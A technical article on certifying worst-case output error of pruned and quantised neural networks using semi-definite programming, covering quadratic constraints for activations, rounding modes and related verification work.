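# Bounding the worst-case output error of pruned and quantised neural networks with semi-definite programming

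## Pruning, quantisation and the idea of a worst-case bound

Pruning and quantisation are common ways to make a trained neural network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Pruning removes parts of the network, and quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits. Engineers use both to fit networks onto phones, sensors and controllers. The compressed network often scores about as well as the original on test data, but on some inputs their outputs differ, perhaps by a lot. Solving a semi-definite program (SDP), a kind of convex optimisation problem, can give an upper bound on this difference that holds for every input in a stated set.

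That number is an error bound. The original network is the reference network, the pruned or quantised version is the compressed network, and the inputs for which the bound holds are the input set. Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, developed the method for networks that run on local devices with limited memory, computing power and energy. They hoped the bounds would give some certainty to people who use such networks in safety-critical systems.

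### What a network computes and what compression changes

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers x and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and then applies an activation function φ to every entry:

next layer = φ(Wx + b)

Each entry of the result is the output of one neuron. The last layer usually has no activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two older choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which has the same shape but runs from 0 to 1.

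Without activation functions, the worst-case error would be easy to calculate. A chain of matrix multiplications collapses into a single matrix, so the difference between two such networks is also a single matrix (plus a constant). If every input is between −1 and 1, the largest value that a row of that matrix can produce is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, reached when the input is 1 wherever the entry is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. This method doesn't work with activation functions. A ReLU neuron is off for some inputs and on for others, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, which is about a trillion for 40 neurons.

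Pruning either sets individual weights to zero or removes whole neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. Engineers usually choose what to remove by magnitude, on the assumption that the smallest weights matter least, and often do some retraining afterwards.

Quantisation replaces each number by a nearby one that a coarser format can hold. In a fixed-point format a set number of bits holds the whole part and a set number holds the fraction. The numbers that the format can represent are then evenly spaced, and the spacing is the step size Δ. Two fractional bits give Δ = 2⁻² = 0.25, so a weight of 0.8 has to become 0.75. Rounding toward zero follows the formula

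q(s) = sgn(s) · Δ · ⌊|s|/Δ⌋

in which the half-brackets mean "round down to a whole number": 0.8/0.25 is 3.2, which rounds down to 3, and 3 × 0.25 is 0.75. (In the version that Li and colleagues print, Δ multiplies inside the brackets and divides outside, which would send 0.8 to 0. It looks like a misprint.) Rounding this way loses less than one step per number, and rounding to the nearest step would lose at most half of one. A fixed-point format also has a largest number, and hardware often deals with anything beyond it by clamping, which means replacing it with the nearest end of the range.

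An error of 0.05 in one weight is often harmless, but every layer multiplies the errors from earlier layers by its own weights and adds new ones. Whether these errors cancel or accumulate depends on the input.

### Why test accuracy and sampling fall short

Engineers usually judge a compressed network by its accuracy on a test set. Li and colleagues cite a typical success, in which Gong and co-workers (2014) compressed a 1,000-category image classifier by a factor of 16 to 24 and lost only 1% of its accuracy. For a photo app, test accuracy may be a sufficient measure.

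Accuracy, however, is an average that measures only whether the highest score went to the right category. If accuracy falls by one percentage point on 10,000 images, 100 images that used to be classified correctly could now be wrong. It could also be that 600 are now wrong and 500 others are now right. In either case, accuracy does not measure how far the scores moved. When the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the mean error can also hide large deviations. An error of 50 degrees on one test input in 10,000 adds 0.005 degrees to the mean.

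One way to estimate the worst-case error is to run the original and compressed networks on many inputs and record the largest difference between their outputs. This is worth doing, but a safety argument needs an upper bound on the error, and testing gives only a lower bound because the sampled inputs may not include the worst one.

An estimate from random samples can miss the worst-case error entirely. Take a neuron with ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, with ten weights of 1 and a bias of −9. Its output is max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9), which is zero almost everywhere but reaches 1 when all ten inputs equal 1. Suppose an engineer prunes this neuron because it never fired on the test data. The compressed network agrees exactly with the reference network except near that corner, which takes up one part in 2¹⁰ × 10! of the input set, or about one in 3.7 billion. A test on a million random inputs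 will almost certainly find no deviation. The worst-case deviation is 1 times the weight the next layer gives this neuron, and if the inputs are sensor readings, a fault that drives all ten to the top of their range would produce it.

Gradient-based search does not help much here, because the deviation is zero nearly everywhere and so its gradient is zero there too. Anyone can find the corner by reading the weights of this one neuron, but that stops working in a deep network, where a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons.

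Research on adversarial examples has already run into the problem of estimating a worst case by search. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers tested proposed defences with the best search for bad inputs they had, and then somebody found a better search. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe one defence that was broken within five days and seven from a single conference that were broken by one group. Their earlier paper, *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), explains that a heuristic attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. I see no reason why searching for the worst compression error would be more reliable.

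### A proof made of quadratic inequalities

An upper bound requires a proof, and these proofs all have the same simple form, which a single neuron can illustrate. Let the reference network be a = ReLU(0.8x) and the compressed network b = ReLU(0.75x), with x anywhere between −1 and 1, and write e = a − b for the error. The worst case is clearly 0.05, at x = 1, but the aim is to derive it by a method that also works when the answer is not obvious.

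The first ingredient is the quadratic constraint: a quadratic inequality that is true of every input-output pair of an activation function, a rounding function or an input set. When the input of a ReLU changes, its output changes in the same direction or stays put, and never by more than the input did. (A function whose rate of change between any two points lies between two fixed numbers is slope-restricted. For ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, 0 and 1 will do.) The inputs of the two neurons differ by 0.05x, so e lies between 0 and 0.05x, and a single inequality captures this for both signs of x:

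e(0.05x − e) ≥ 0

Another inequality, 1 − x² ≥ 0, describes the input set. From here on the proof uses only the inequalities, not the ReLU itself. They allow some combinations of values that never occur, such as e = 0.02 at x = 1. An easier problem that allows every true behaviour and some impossible ones is called a relaxation. Because the relaxation includes every true behaviour, the method's bound is never smaller than the true worst case. A method with this property is called sound.

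The second ingredient, the S-procedure, proves one quadratic inequality by adding multiples of others that are known to hold. To show that e² ≤ γ for some number γ, look for non-negative numbers λ and μ such that

e² − γ + λ·e(0.05x − e) + μ·(1 − x²) ≤ 0 for all e and x

Wherever the two constraints hold, the added terms are zero or positive. Since the total is not positive, e² − γ cannot be positive either. The weights λ and μ are called multipliers. With λ = 2 and μ = γ = 0.0025, the left side simplifies to −(e − 0.05x)², which is never positive because it is the negative of a square. Hence e² ≤ 0.0025, and the error is at most 0.05. A reader can check this by hand without knowing how λ was chosen. An error bound together with the multipliers that prove it is called a certificate.

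For a network with dozens of neurons nobody will guess the multipliers, so a computer has to find them. The left side of the inequality is a quadratic expression in e and x, and a symmetric matrix M holds its coefficients:

| | e | x | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 1 − λ | 0.025λ | 0 |
| **x** | 0.025λ | −μ | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | μ − γ |

The expression is never positive exactly when M has no positive eigenvalue, which mathematicians write as M ⪯ 0. Every entry of M depends linearly on the unknowns λ, μ and γ. A condition of this kind is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and its general form is F₀ + y₁F₁ + … + yₘFₘ ⪯ 0, with fixed symmetric matrices F and unknown numbers y. Asking for the best bound that the LMI permits gives the SDP:

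minimise γ subject to M ⪯ 0, λ ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0

This problem is convex because any mixture of two valid sets of multipliers is also valid and the objective is linear. A solver therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global, as a search for bad inputs can. The multipliers also do not have to be optimal for the bound to hold. Suppose the solver stops early at λ = 3, with μ = γ = 0.0028125. The matrix condition still holds, and the resulting bound of about 0.053 is valid, though slightly looser than the achievable 0.05. A search over inputs that stops early underestimates the worst-case error by an unknown amount.

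However, solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and satisfy the matrix condition only up to a small error, so a strict proof needs a check afterwards. The bound also equals the true worst case in this example because the example is tiny. In larger networks, the relaxation admits impossible behaviours that usually push the bound above the true worst case. The gap between the two is the bound's conservatism.

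### From control theory to compressed networks

The technique of replacing a function with an inequality, used for the ReLU above, is much older than these networks. In the 1940s Lur'e (also spelled Lurie), Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union studied control systems that were linear except for one component in the actuator, such as a valve that opens only so far. An engineer may not know the exact curve of such a component but may know that it is sector-bounded, which means that its graph lies between two straight lines through the origin. A system is absolutely stable if it settles down for every curve in the sector.

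Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994) trace the later history in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*. The criteria of Lur'e and his contemporaries were in effect LMIs, but people solved them by hand, which limited them to systems of second or third order. In the early 1960s Yakubovich, Popov, Kalman and others found graphical tests that coped with larger systems but did not extend usefully to more than one nonlinearity. That limit would have ruled out neural networks, in which every neuron is a nonlinearity. In the 1980s Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii treated the problem with several nonlinearities as a convex optimisation problem and solved it by computer. In 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods that handle LMIs directly and turned out to be very fast in practice.

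A second line of work supplied the idea of comparing two outputs. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) looked for conditions under which a feedback system is bounded and continuous. Continuity requires that a small change in the input make only a small change in the output, so it involves comparing two runs of the system, while boundedness concerns only one. The sequel, *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II* (1966), dealt with sector nonlinearities. Control theorists use the term incremental stability when they compare two runs in this way, and Li and colleagues identify it as related to their own problem.

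Researchers began applying SDPs to adversarial robustness in 2018. In *Certified Defenses*, Raghunathan and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of neurons between input and output. They trained such a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and certified that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push its test error above 35%. Without an attack, the error was 4.2%. The gap between the two figures reflects both the network's real vulnerability and the looseness of the bound, and the certificate alone cannot show how much each contributes.

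Raghunathan and colleagues' second SDP, later that year, handled ReLU networks of any depth. It starts from an exact description of z = ReLU(x) by three conditions: z(z − x) = 0, z ≥ x and z ≥ 0. The first forces z to be either x or 0, and the other two pick the larger. To relax the problem, they replace every product of two unknowns with a new unknown, collect these in a matrix, and require only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalue. A matrix of actual products would also have rank one, but they drop that requirement because it is not convex. The SDP then maximises over a set that contains every real behaviour of the network, so its answer is an upper bound.

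Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, went back to the multipliers of control theory. Their framework, DeepSDP, removes the activation functions from the network and keeps the quadratic constraints that they satisfy, so that whatever holds for the constrained network holds for the real one. It is not limited to ReLU. The user also states a safe set, a region in which the outputs ought to stay, and the LMI has three parts:

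M(input set) + M(activations) + M(safe set) ⪯ 0

If a solver finds multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality, every input in the input set leads to an output in the safe set. If it finds none, the network may still be safe, because the relaxation may be too loose to prove it. In one example, a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons controls a simulated system with two state variables. Fazlyab and colleagues certified that once both variables are between −0.65 and 0.65, they stay in that range.

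DeepSDP also exploits the neurons' shared activation function, which means the slope restriction applies to any pair of neurons, even in different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues found that these extra constraints tightened the bounds markedly in deep networks. The one-neuron example suggests that pairwise constraints matter even more for compression, because its whole proof rests on an inequality between a neuron and its compressed version.

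Li and colleagues adapted this framework to compare a reference network with its compressed version. They put the neurons of both networks into one list, added constraints for the rounding of the input, and replaced the safe set with the error bound. By their theorem, any solution of the resulting SDP gives an error bound, and they tested the method on small random networks. Pruning and quantisation are special cases of the similarity problem, their name for the general question of how far apart the outputs of any two networks can be on a given input set.

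The earlier SDPs compare one network's outputs with a safe set, or with its own outputs at nearby inputs. Running them separately on the reference and compressed networks does not determine how far apart the two networks' outputs are. If DeepSDP certifies that both outputs lie between 2 and 5, it follows only that they differ by at most 3, and the bound would be the same if the networks were identical. Extending DeepSDP to bound the difference directly is a short step mathematically, since the difference between two feed-forward networks with the same input is itself a feed-forward network. The resulting bound is useful because each neuron stays tied to its counterpart, so the proof can take into account how small the changes from compression are.

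## Stating exactly what is to be bounded

Two engineers can compress the same network in the same way and correctly arrive at different error bounds. They may differ on whether to give the original and compressed networks identical inputs or round the compressed network's inputs first, or on whether to bound each output separately or all of them together. They have to make these choices before any computation starts, and the choices affect both the size of the bound and its uses.

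### The similarity problem

Li and colleagues begin with two networks, f₁ and f₂, and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that lie in a given set. The similarity problem is to find numbers γ, γ₁, γ₂ and γₓ for which

‖f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x₁‖² + γ₂‖x₂‖² + γₓ‖x₁ − x₂‖²

holds for every permitted pair of inputs. The double bars stand for the 2-norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For compression, f₁ is the reference network, f₂ is the compressed network, and x₂ is either x₁ itself or a rounded copy of it.

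The constant γ covers any output difference that remains when both inputs are zero. If rounding turns a bias of 0.3 into 0.25, the outputs can differ even at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the other three terms vanish.

The terms with γ₁ and γ₂ grow with the inputs, as the effect of a wrong weight does. For the earlier neuron ReLU(0.8x) and its compressed version ReLU(0.75x), the error e is at most 0.05 for x between −1 and 1. The bound e² ≤ 0.0025x², with γ₁ = 0.0025 and the other coefficients zero, gives the same limit of 0.05 at x = 1 but tightens to 0.005 at x = 0.1. It also holds outside that range. When both networks receive the same input, γ₁ and γ₂ multiply the same quantity, so one of them is enough.

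The coefficient γₓ accounts for the distance between the two inputs. If f₁ and f₂ are the same network and the other coefficients are zero, the output changes by at most √γₓ per unit of change in the input. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, a version of the continuity that Zames studied in feedback systems.

To see the terms together, let the compressed neuron receive a rounded input x₂, with a step size of 0.25 and rounding toward zero. The values entering the two ReLUs differ by 0.8x₁ − 0.75x₂, which equals 0.05x₁ + 0.75(x₁ − x₂), and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. One valid bound is

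e² ≤ 0.011875x₁² + 0.7125(x₁ − x₂)²

With x₁ between −1 and 1, x₁² is at most 1 and the rounding gap x₁ − x₂ stays below 0.25 in size, so the error stays below 0.2375. This is the smallest possible bound, because as x₁ approaches 1 from below, x₂ stays at 0.75 and the error approaches 0.8 − 0.5625 = 0.2375. Rounding the input as well as the weight makes the worst-case error almost five times as large as rounding the weight alone.

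The same recipe turns any solution with non-negative coefficients into one number over a box. If input i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then ‖x₁‖² is at most B, the sum over all inputs of the larger of lᵢ² and uᵢ². Let D be the sum of the squared largest rounding gaps. As long as rounding keeps x₂ within the same limits,

error ≤ √(γ + (γ₁ + γ₂)B + γₓD)

For n inputs between −1 and 1, B is n, and D is nΔ² when rounding can lose up to a full step. For an image of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, B is 784, so even a γ₁ of 0.001 permits an error of 0.89 on its own.

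Many sets of coefficients are valid for the same pair of networks, and the best set depends on the box. In the one-neuron example, γ₁ = 0.005 and γₓ = 1.125 also work. They give a smaller bound wherever x₁ lies on the grid, but over the whole box they give 0.274 instead of 0.2375. Anyone who wants only the single number can set γ₁, γ₂ and γₓ to zero and minimise γ. This never gives a looser result than converting afterwards, provided the SDP includes the box limits for both inputs and the limit on the rounding gap. The extra terms are useful when the bound should shrink for small inputs.

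### Which inputs to compare, and over how large a box

Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, give both networks the same input x, so the bound covers only the error caused by changing the network. This suits a camera whose pixels are already 8-bit integers. Li and colleagues instead give the second network a rounded input x₂, which suits an analogue sensor that the device reads coarsely, if the reference network is taken to have the exact reading.

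*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) takes a third approach and restricts the input set to the grid points that the input format can represent. Neither network receives a value between grid points, so the certified error doesn't include the rounding of the sensor reading. The two inputs can still differ, however. In the paper's worked example, the integer input 9 enters the compressed network as 9/16 and the reference network as 9/15, because *QEBVerif* normalises the reference input by dividing by the length of the integer range. The certified error therefore includes a mismatch in scale of about 6%, which would fall to 0.4% with 8-bit inputs.

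The worst-case error depends greatly on x₂ being paired with x₁. If the one-neuron networks could receive any two inputs between −1 and 1, the worst-case error would be 0.8, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, nevertheless calculate the possible outputs of the two networks separately and then subtract. When they made the calculations share their inputs, the average width of the error intervals hardly changed (361.18 against 361.11), probably because their method estimates the hidden neurons of the two networks independently in either case. An SDP that ties each neuron to its counterpart should lose much more precision if the inputs are not paired.

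The box should contain every input for which someone intends to rely on the bound. Small changes to the box can have a large effect on the worst-case error. The pruned neuron in the previous section, max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9), fires only near the corner where all ten inputs equal 1. If the upper limit of each input is 0.9, the sum never exceeds 9 and pruning the neuron causes no error, but the bound then doesn't cover a sensor reading of 0.95.

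Larger boxes also make the relaxation looser. Debbas and colleagues tested ten networks from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They quantised each network in three ways and computed an interval that must contain the error of each output. With their tighter method, the average width of these intervals was:

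| Each input may vary by | Average width of the error interval |
|---|---|
| ±3/256 | 1.4 |
| ±6/256 | 4.7 |
| ±13/256 | 111.9 |
| ±19/256 | 326.5 |
| ±26/256 | 705.6 |

The box became less than nine times wider in each direction, but the bound grew by a factor of 500. Very little of this growth can be quantisation error. At ±19/256 the bounds for 6-bit and 10-bit networks differed by less than 0.3%, although the 10-bit format has steps 16 times finer. An SDP relaxes the problem differently, so these figures don't carry over to it, but they are a good reason not to choose a larger box than necessary just to be safe.

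### One norm or a bound for each output

The similarity problem measures the error across all outputs with one norm, so one SDP is enough. If the 2-norm of the error is at most 0.2, each output's error is also at most 0.2, but five errors of up to 0.2 each can have a 2-norm of up to 0.45. *QEBVerif* instead uses the largest error of any output, and *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks* uses the sum of the absolute errors.

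A norm makes little sense when the outputs have different units. If one output is a steering angle in degrees and another a speed in metres per second, the sum of their squares depends on the choice of units. An engineer can divide each output by its tolerable error before taking the norm, or bound the outputs one at a time, which takes one SDP per output. Separate intervals, such as those of Debbas and colleagues, also preserve the sign of the error, which a norm discards. In the example, rounding toward zero never increases the neuron's output, so the error lies between 0 and 0.2375. That fact could be useful in a controller for which only underestimates are dangerous.

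A classifier's label depends on the gaps between its highest score and each of the others. If the 2-norm of the error in the scores is at most ε, the gap between any two scores can shrink by at most √2·ε, so the label stays the same wherever the reference network's winning margin exceeds √2·ε. If we know only that each score changes by at most ε, the margin must exceed 2ε to guarantee the same label. Bounding the change in each gap directly usually gives a tighter bound than either of these.

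Zhang and colleagues bound only the score of the class that the reference network predicts. This takes less computation, but it doesn't ensure that the compressed network predicts the same class. The score of that class may stay the same while another class's score rises above it.

### What the compressed network rounds

The simplest form of quantisation rounds only the weights and biases. The device converts them back to floating-point numbers when it runs the network, so the arithmetic is unchanged. Mathematically, the compressed network is then the original network with slightly different weights and biases. Rounding the inputs as well adds another source of error. Integer hardware also rounds and clamps the output of every hidden neuron. Zhang and colleagues call such a network fully quantised, and note that integer operations consume much less energy than floating-point ones.

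To write down what integer hardware computes, start with the formats. A format has a total of Q bits, of which F hold the fraction, and it stores a real number s as the integer

ŝ = clamp(round(2^F · s), lowest, highest)

which represents the value ŝ/2^F. The integers run from 0 to 2^Q − 1 in an unsigned format and from −2^(Q−1) to 2^(Q−1) − 1 in a signed one. Let Fin, Fw, Fb and Fh be the numbers of fractional bits for inputs, weights, biases and hidden neurons. Debbas and colleagues, who follow *QEBVerif* in this, give these equations for layer i of a network with N layers:

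â⁽ⁱ⁾ = 2^(Fᵢ) · Ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾x̂⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + 2^(Fh − Fb) · b̂⁽ⁱ⁾

x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = clamp(round(â⁽ⁱ⁾), 0, C) for the hidden layers

ŷ = 2^(−Fh) · â⁽ᴺ⁾ for the output

Here Ŵ, b̂ and x̂ contain integers, and C is the largest integer of the hidden format. The powers of two convert between formats. In the first layer, the product of an integer weight and an integer input is 2^(Fw + Fin) times the real value it represents. The hidden format scales values by 2^Fh, so F₁ = Fh − Fw − Fin. In later layers the inputs are already scaled by 2^Fh, so Fᵢ = −Fw. There is no separate ReLU because clamping at 0 has the same effect.

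The neuron ReLU(0.8x) shows the effect of each level. Let weights and hidden values have two fractional bits and inputs have four, as in the worked example in *QEBVerif*, and let x = 0.6. Rounding to the nearest integer stores the weight as 3 and the input as 10. The first equation gives 3 × 10/16 = 1.875, which rounds to 2, so the output is 2/4 = 0.5. The reference network outputs 0.48.

| What the compressed network rounds | Output, rounding to nearest | Error | Output, rounding toward zero | Error |
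|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight | 0.450 | 0.030 | 0.450 | 0.030 |
| weight and input | 0.469 | 0.011 | 0.422 | 0.058 |
| weight, input and hidden value | 0.500 | −0.020 | 0.250 | 0.230 |

More rounding can reduce the error at a particular input, because errors of opposite sign cancel, but the worst-case error over a set of inputs can still increase. For a small network with two inputs, Zhang and colleagues found a worst-case error over nine grid points of 0.044 with only the weights quantised and 0.067 with full quantisation. A bound of 0.05 that was correct for the first network would have been wrong for the fully quantised version, which is the one that runs on integer hardware.

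Li and colleagues quantise weights, biases and inputs. They ignore clamping, also called saturation, and the rounding of activations. Clamping is more dangerous than rounding because a rounding error never exceeds one step, while a clamping error equals the amount by which the value overshoots the range. With 4 bits, two of them fractional, the largest value in an unsigned format is 3.75, so a hidden value of 5 is clamped with an error of 1.25.

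An engineer can check whether it is safe to neglect saturation in weights, biases and inputs by comparing their values with the range of the format. For example, the signed 8-bit input format that Debbas and colleagues specify has eight fractional bits and covers only −0.5 to about 0.496. Their test boxes are centred on a point with one coordinate at exactly −0.5, so half of each box lies outside the range in that direction. Hidden values are harder to check because the engineer must first bound how large they can become.

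### Rounding toward zero, down, or to the nearest step

The word "rounding" covers several functions that a worst-case bound has to distinguish. Li and colleagues call their quantiser floor, but its formula, given in the previous section, rounds the absolute value down and so truncates toward zero. Floor always rounds down, so the two functions agree on positive numbers and differ by a full step on negative numbers that lie between grid points. With Δ = 0.25:

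| Value | Toward zero | Floor | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| −0.8 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| −0.9 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

It is easy to apply floor by accident, because most hardware stores signed integers in two's complement, where dropping the last bits of a negative number rounds it down rather than toward zero. This doesn't matter for hidden ReLU neurons, which turn negative values into zero, but it can invalidate the bound when it happens to weights, biases or signed inputs.

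Rounding to the nearest step reduces the largest value of ‖x₁ − x₂‖² from nΔ² to nΔ²/4, which halves input rounding's contribution to the error when the other terms are small. Debbas and colleagues round a value exactly halfway between two steps to the nearest even integer, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4.

The rounding mode also determines where x₂ can lie. If an input runs from 0 to 0.9, rounding to nearest can produce 1.0, which is outside the box. Truncation toward zero keeps values inside any box that contains zero, but if the lower limit is 0.3, it can produce 0.25. The limits for x₂ have to include these values, or the bound the SDP certifies won't cover some inputs the compressed network receives.

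### Pruned weights and removed neurons

The same kind of claim applies to pruning. If pruning only sets individual weights to zero, every neuron in the original network still has a counterpart in the pruned one, so we can compare the two networks neuron by neuron in the proof.

Removing a whole neuron deletes one row of a layer's weight matrix, the corresponding bias, and one column of the next layer's matrix. If a layer of 50 neurons loses 20, its matrix has 30 rows left and the next has 30 columns. The similarity problem permits these changes in size because it compares only the outputs. Drummond and colleagues allow the two networks to have different widths in every layer and different numbers of layers, as long as both have the same numbers of inputs and outputs. They choose the small network's weights by solving the SDP, so as to keep the worst-case error low.

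An engineer can instead keep the network's original shape and set the removed neuron's outgoing weights to zero, which gives exactly the same outputs. Zeroing the incoming weights is not enough, because the neuron would still produce the constant φ(b), where b is its bias. For a sigmoid neuron, this constant is 0.5 even if the bias is also zero.

Retraining after pruning can change every remaining weight, so the comparison with the reference network has to use the final weights. When pruning and quantisation are separate stages, their error bounds add. If the pruned network's output is within 0.10 of the reference network's, and the quantised network's output is within 0.05 of the pruned network's on the same inputs, then the total error relative to the reference is at most 0.15. Comparing the quantised network directly with the reference could give a smaller bound, because the errors of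 the two stages may partly cancel.

### One compressed network or a whole family

So far the compressed network has had fixed weights, so its certificate no longer applies if later tuning moves even one weight by one step. We can instead bound the error for every network whose weights lie within a given distance of the reference network's. *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this for inputs, weights and activations together. This kind of bound can be computed before choosing a rounding rule, and it also covers methods that decide separately for each weight whether to round up or down, which allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different networks when there are 1,000 weights.

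The bound for a family is larger because it has to cover the worst member. Rounding a weight from 0.8 to 0.75 causes an error of at most 0.05 for inputs between −1 and 1. If the weight can be anything within one step (0.25) of 0.8, it can be as low as 0.55 or as high as 1.05, and the worst-case error is 0.25. The problem is also harder to solve. Multiplying an unknown activation by a weight is a linear operation when the weight is known, as it is in a fixed network. In a family the weight is unknown too, so Dang and colleagues have to solve a bilinear problem, which contains products of two unknowns.

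Their guarantee covers very many networks on a finite dataset, whereas the bound of Li and colleagues covers one network on infinitely many inputs. For a device about to ship with fixed weights, variation in the inputs matters more, so the bound for a fixed network is more useful. A bound over many networks makes more sense earlier, when an engineer is still choosing the number of bits or wants to train a network that will tolerate whatever rounding comes later.

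## Describing activations, rounding and network structure by quadratic constraints

The weights and biases of a fixed pair of networks are known numbers that an SDP can use directly. Activation functions and rounding are nonlinear, so the SDP replaces each of them with quadratic constraints. Every constraint needs a proof, because a false one can push the bound below the real worst case, while omitting a true one can only loosen the bound.

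Most of these proofs take one line, because they use the same fact: if two numbers are at least zero, so is their product.

### Input sets

An input x between l and u satisfies

(x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0

because neither factor is negative. Outside the interval exactly one factor is negative, so the inequality describes the interval exactly. The constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 from the one-neuron example is the case l = −1, u = 1. In a box, every input has its own constraint and its own multiplier.

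Quadratic constraints can describe other shapes too. Fazlyab and colleagues describe any region with flat faces by multiplying pairs of linear inequalities, such as 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 for two sensor readings that can never add up to more than 1. An ellipsoid, the set where ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1, is already described by the quadratic inequality 1 − ‖Ax + b‖² ≥ 0.

The SDP needs only one input variable, x, when both networks receive the same input. When the compressed network receives a rounded copy x₂, Li and colleagues add constraints on the sum and the difference of x₁ and x₂. If both inputs share the limits l and u, the difference satisfies (u − l)² − (x₂ − x₁)² ≥ 0. This constraint lets the inputs differ by as much as u − l, so the SDP also needs the much tighter limit given by the rounding step size.

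### Activation functions

Let s be the value that enters a neuron's activation function and φ(s) the neuron's output. Suppose that the graph of φ lies between the lines αs and βs. Then

(φ(s) − αs)(βs − φ(s)) ≥ 0

because both factors are non-negative when s is positive and both are non-positive when s is negative. This is the sector constraint. For ReLU and tanh, α is 0 and β is 1, which leaves φ(s)(s − φ(s)) ≥ 0.

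The slope restriction compares two points s and t:

(φ(s) − φ(t) − α(s − t))(β(s − t) − φ(s) + φ(t)) ≥ 0

Dividing by (s − t)² gives (m − α)(β − m) ≥ 0, where m is the slope of the line between the two points on the graph, so m lies between α and β. If φ(0) = 0, setting t = 0 recovers the sector constraint. The points s and t can belong to any two neurons with the same activation function, in any layer of either network.

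An activation function that stays between p and r satisfies (φ(s) − p)(r − φ(s)) ≥ 0. For tanh, this becomes 1 − φ(s)² ≥ 0. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at s = 0, so it doesn't fit into any sector until we subtract 0.5. The shifted sigmoid satisfies 0.25 − φ(s)² ≥ 0. To keep the network's output unchanged after the shift, we add half of each row sum of the next weight matrix to the next layer's biases.

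Both tanh and the shifted sigmoid are odd functions, which means that φ(−t) = −φ(t). Putting −t in place of t in the slope restriction therefore gives a further constraint on each pair of neurons. With slopes between 0 and 1 it is

(φ(s) + φ(t))(s + t − φ(s) − φ(t)) ≥ 0

For ReLU, the three conditions that Raghunathan and colleagues start from describe the function exactly:

φ(s) ≥ 0,  φ(s) − s ≥ 0,  φ(s)(φ(s) − s) = 0

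Control theorists call these conditions positivity, positive complement and complementarity. Complementarity is an equality, so its multiplier can have either sign. The other two are linear, but they fit into the same matrix because the SDP's list of variables ends with the constant 1.

Two ReLU neurons with outputs a = φ(s) and b = φ(t) provide four non-negative numbers: a, b, a − s and b − t. Products across the two neurons give

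ab ≥ 0,  a(b − t) ≥ 0,  b(a − s) ≥ 0,  (a − s)(b − t) ≥ 0

Drummond and colleagues say that such cross products are less well known than the constraints on single neurons. Li and colleagues use the first three. The last belongs to a family of constraints described by Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*. Anyone coding from the appendix of Li and colleagues should check the signs, because its illustrative inequality, (s − ReLU(s))σ > 0 for all s and σ, is false. For example, s = −1 and σ = 1 give −1.

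The cross products make the slope restriction redundant for ReLU. Expanding it gives

(a − b)(s − t − a + b) = a(b − t) + b(a − s) − a(a − s) − b(b − t)

and complementarity makes the last two terms zero. What remains is the sum of two cross products, and an SDP that gives each its own multiplier has more freedom than one that only uses their sum. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) also uses positive homogeneity, the fact that ReLU(cs) = c·ReLU(s) for c ≥ 0. Applying the slope restriction to rescaled points only multiplies the same two cross products by a constant, so it adds nothing once they are in the SDP.

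Vahedi Noori and colleagues worked out every purely quadratic constraint that n ReLU neurons satisfy. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, each output is either 0 or |s|, where s is the neuron's input, so a quadratic constraint becomes an inequality in the non-negative numbers |s|. The matrix of that inequality has to be copositive, which means that its quadratic expression is never negative when all the variables are non-negative. Each of the 2ⁿ patterns gives one such condition, so the complete set is mainly useful for finding new constraints. Only ReLU and its mirror image −ReLU(−s) satisfy all the quadratic constraints. These constraints cannot distinguish the two functions because a purely quadratic expression has the same value when every variable changes sign. Adding the linear constraint φ(s) ≥ 0, where φ is the activation function, excludes the mirror image.

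The table shows which properties other activation functions have. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number a instead of setting them to zero. ELU, the exponential linear unit, replaces a negative input s with a(eˢ − 1). In the table, a is between 0 and 1 for leaky ReLU, and above 0 but no greater than 1 for ELU.

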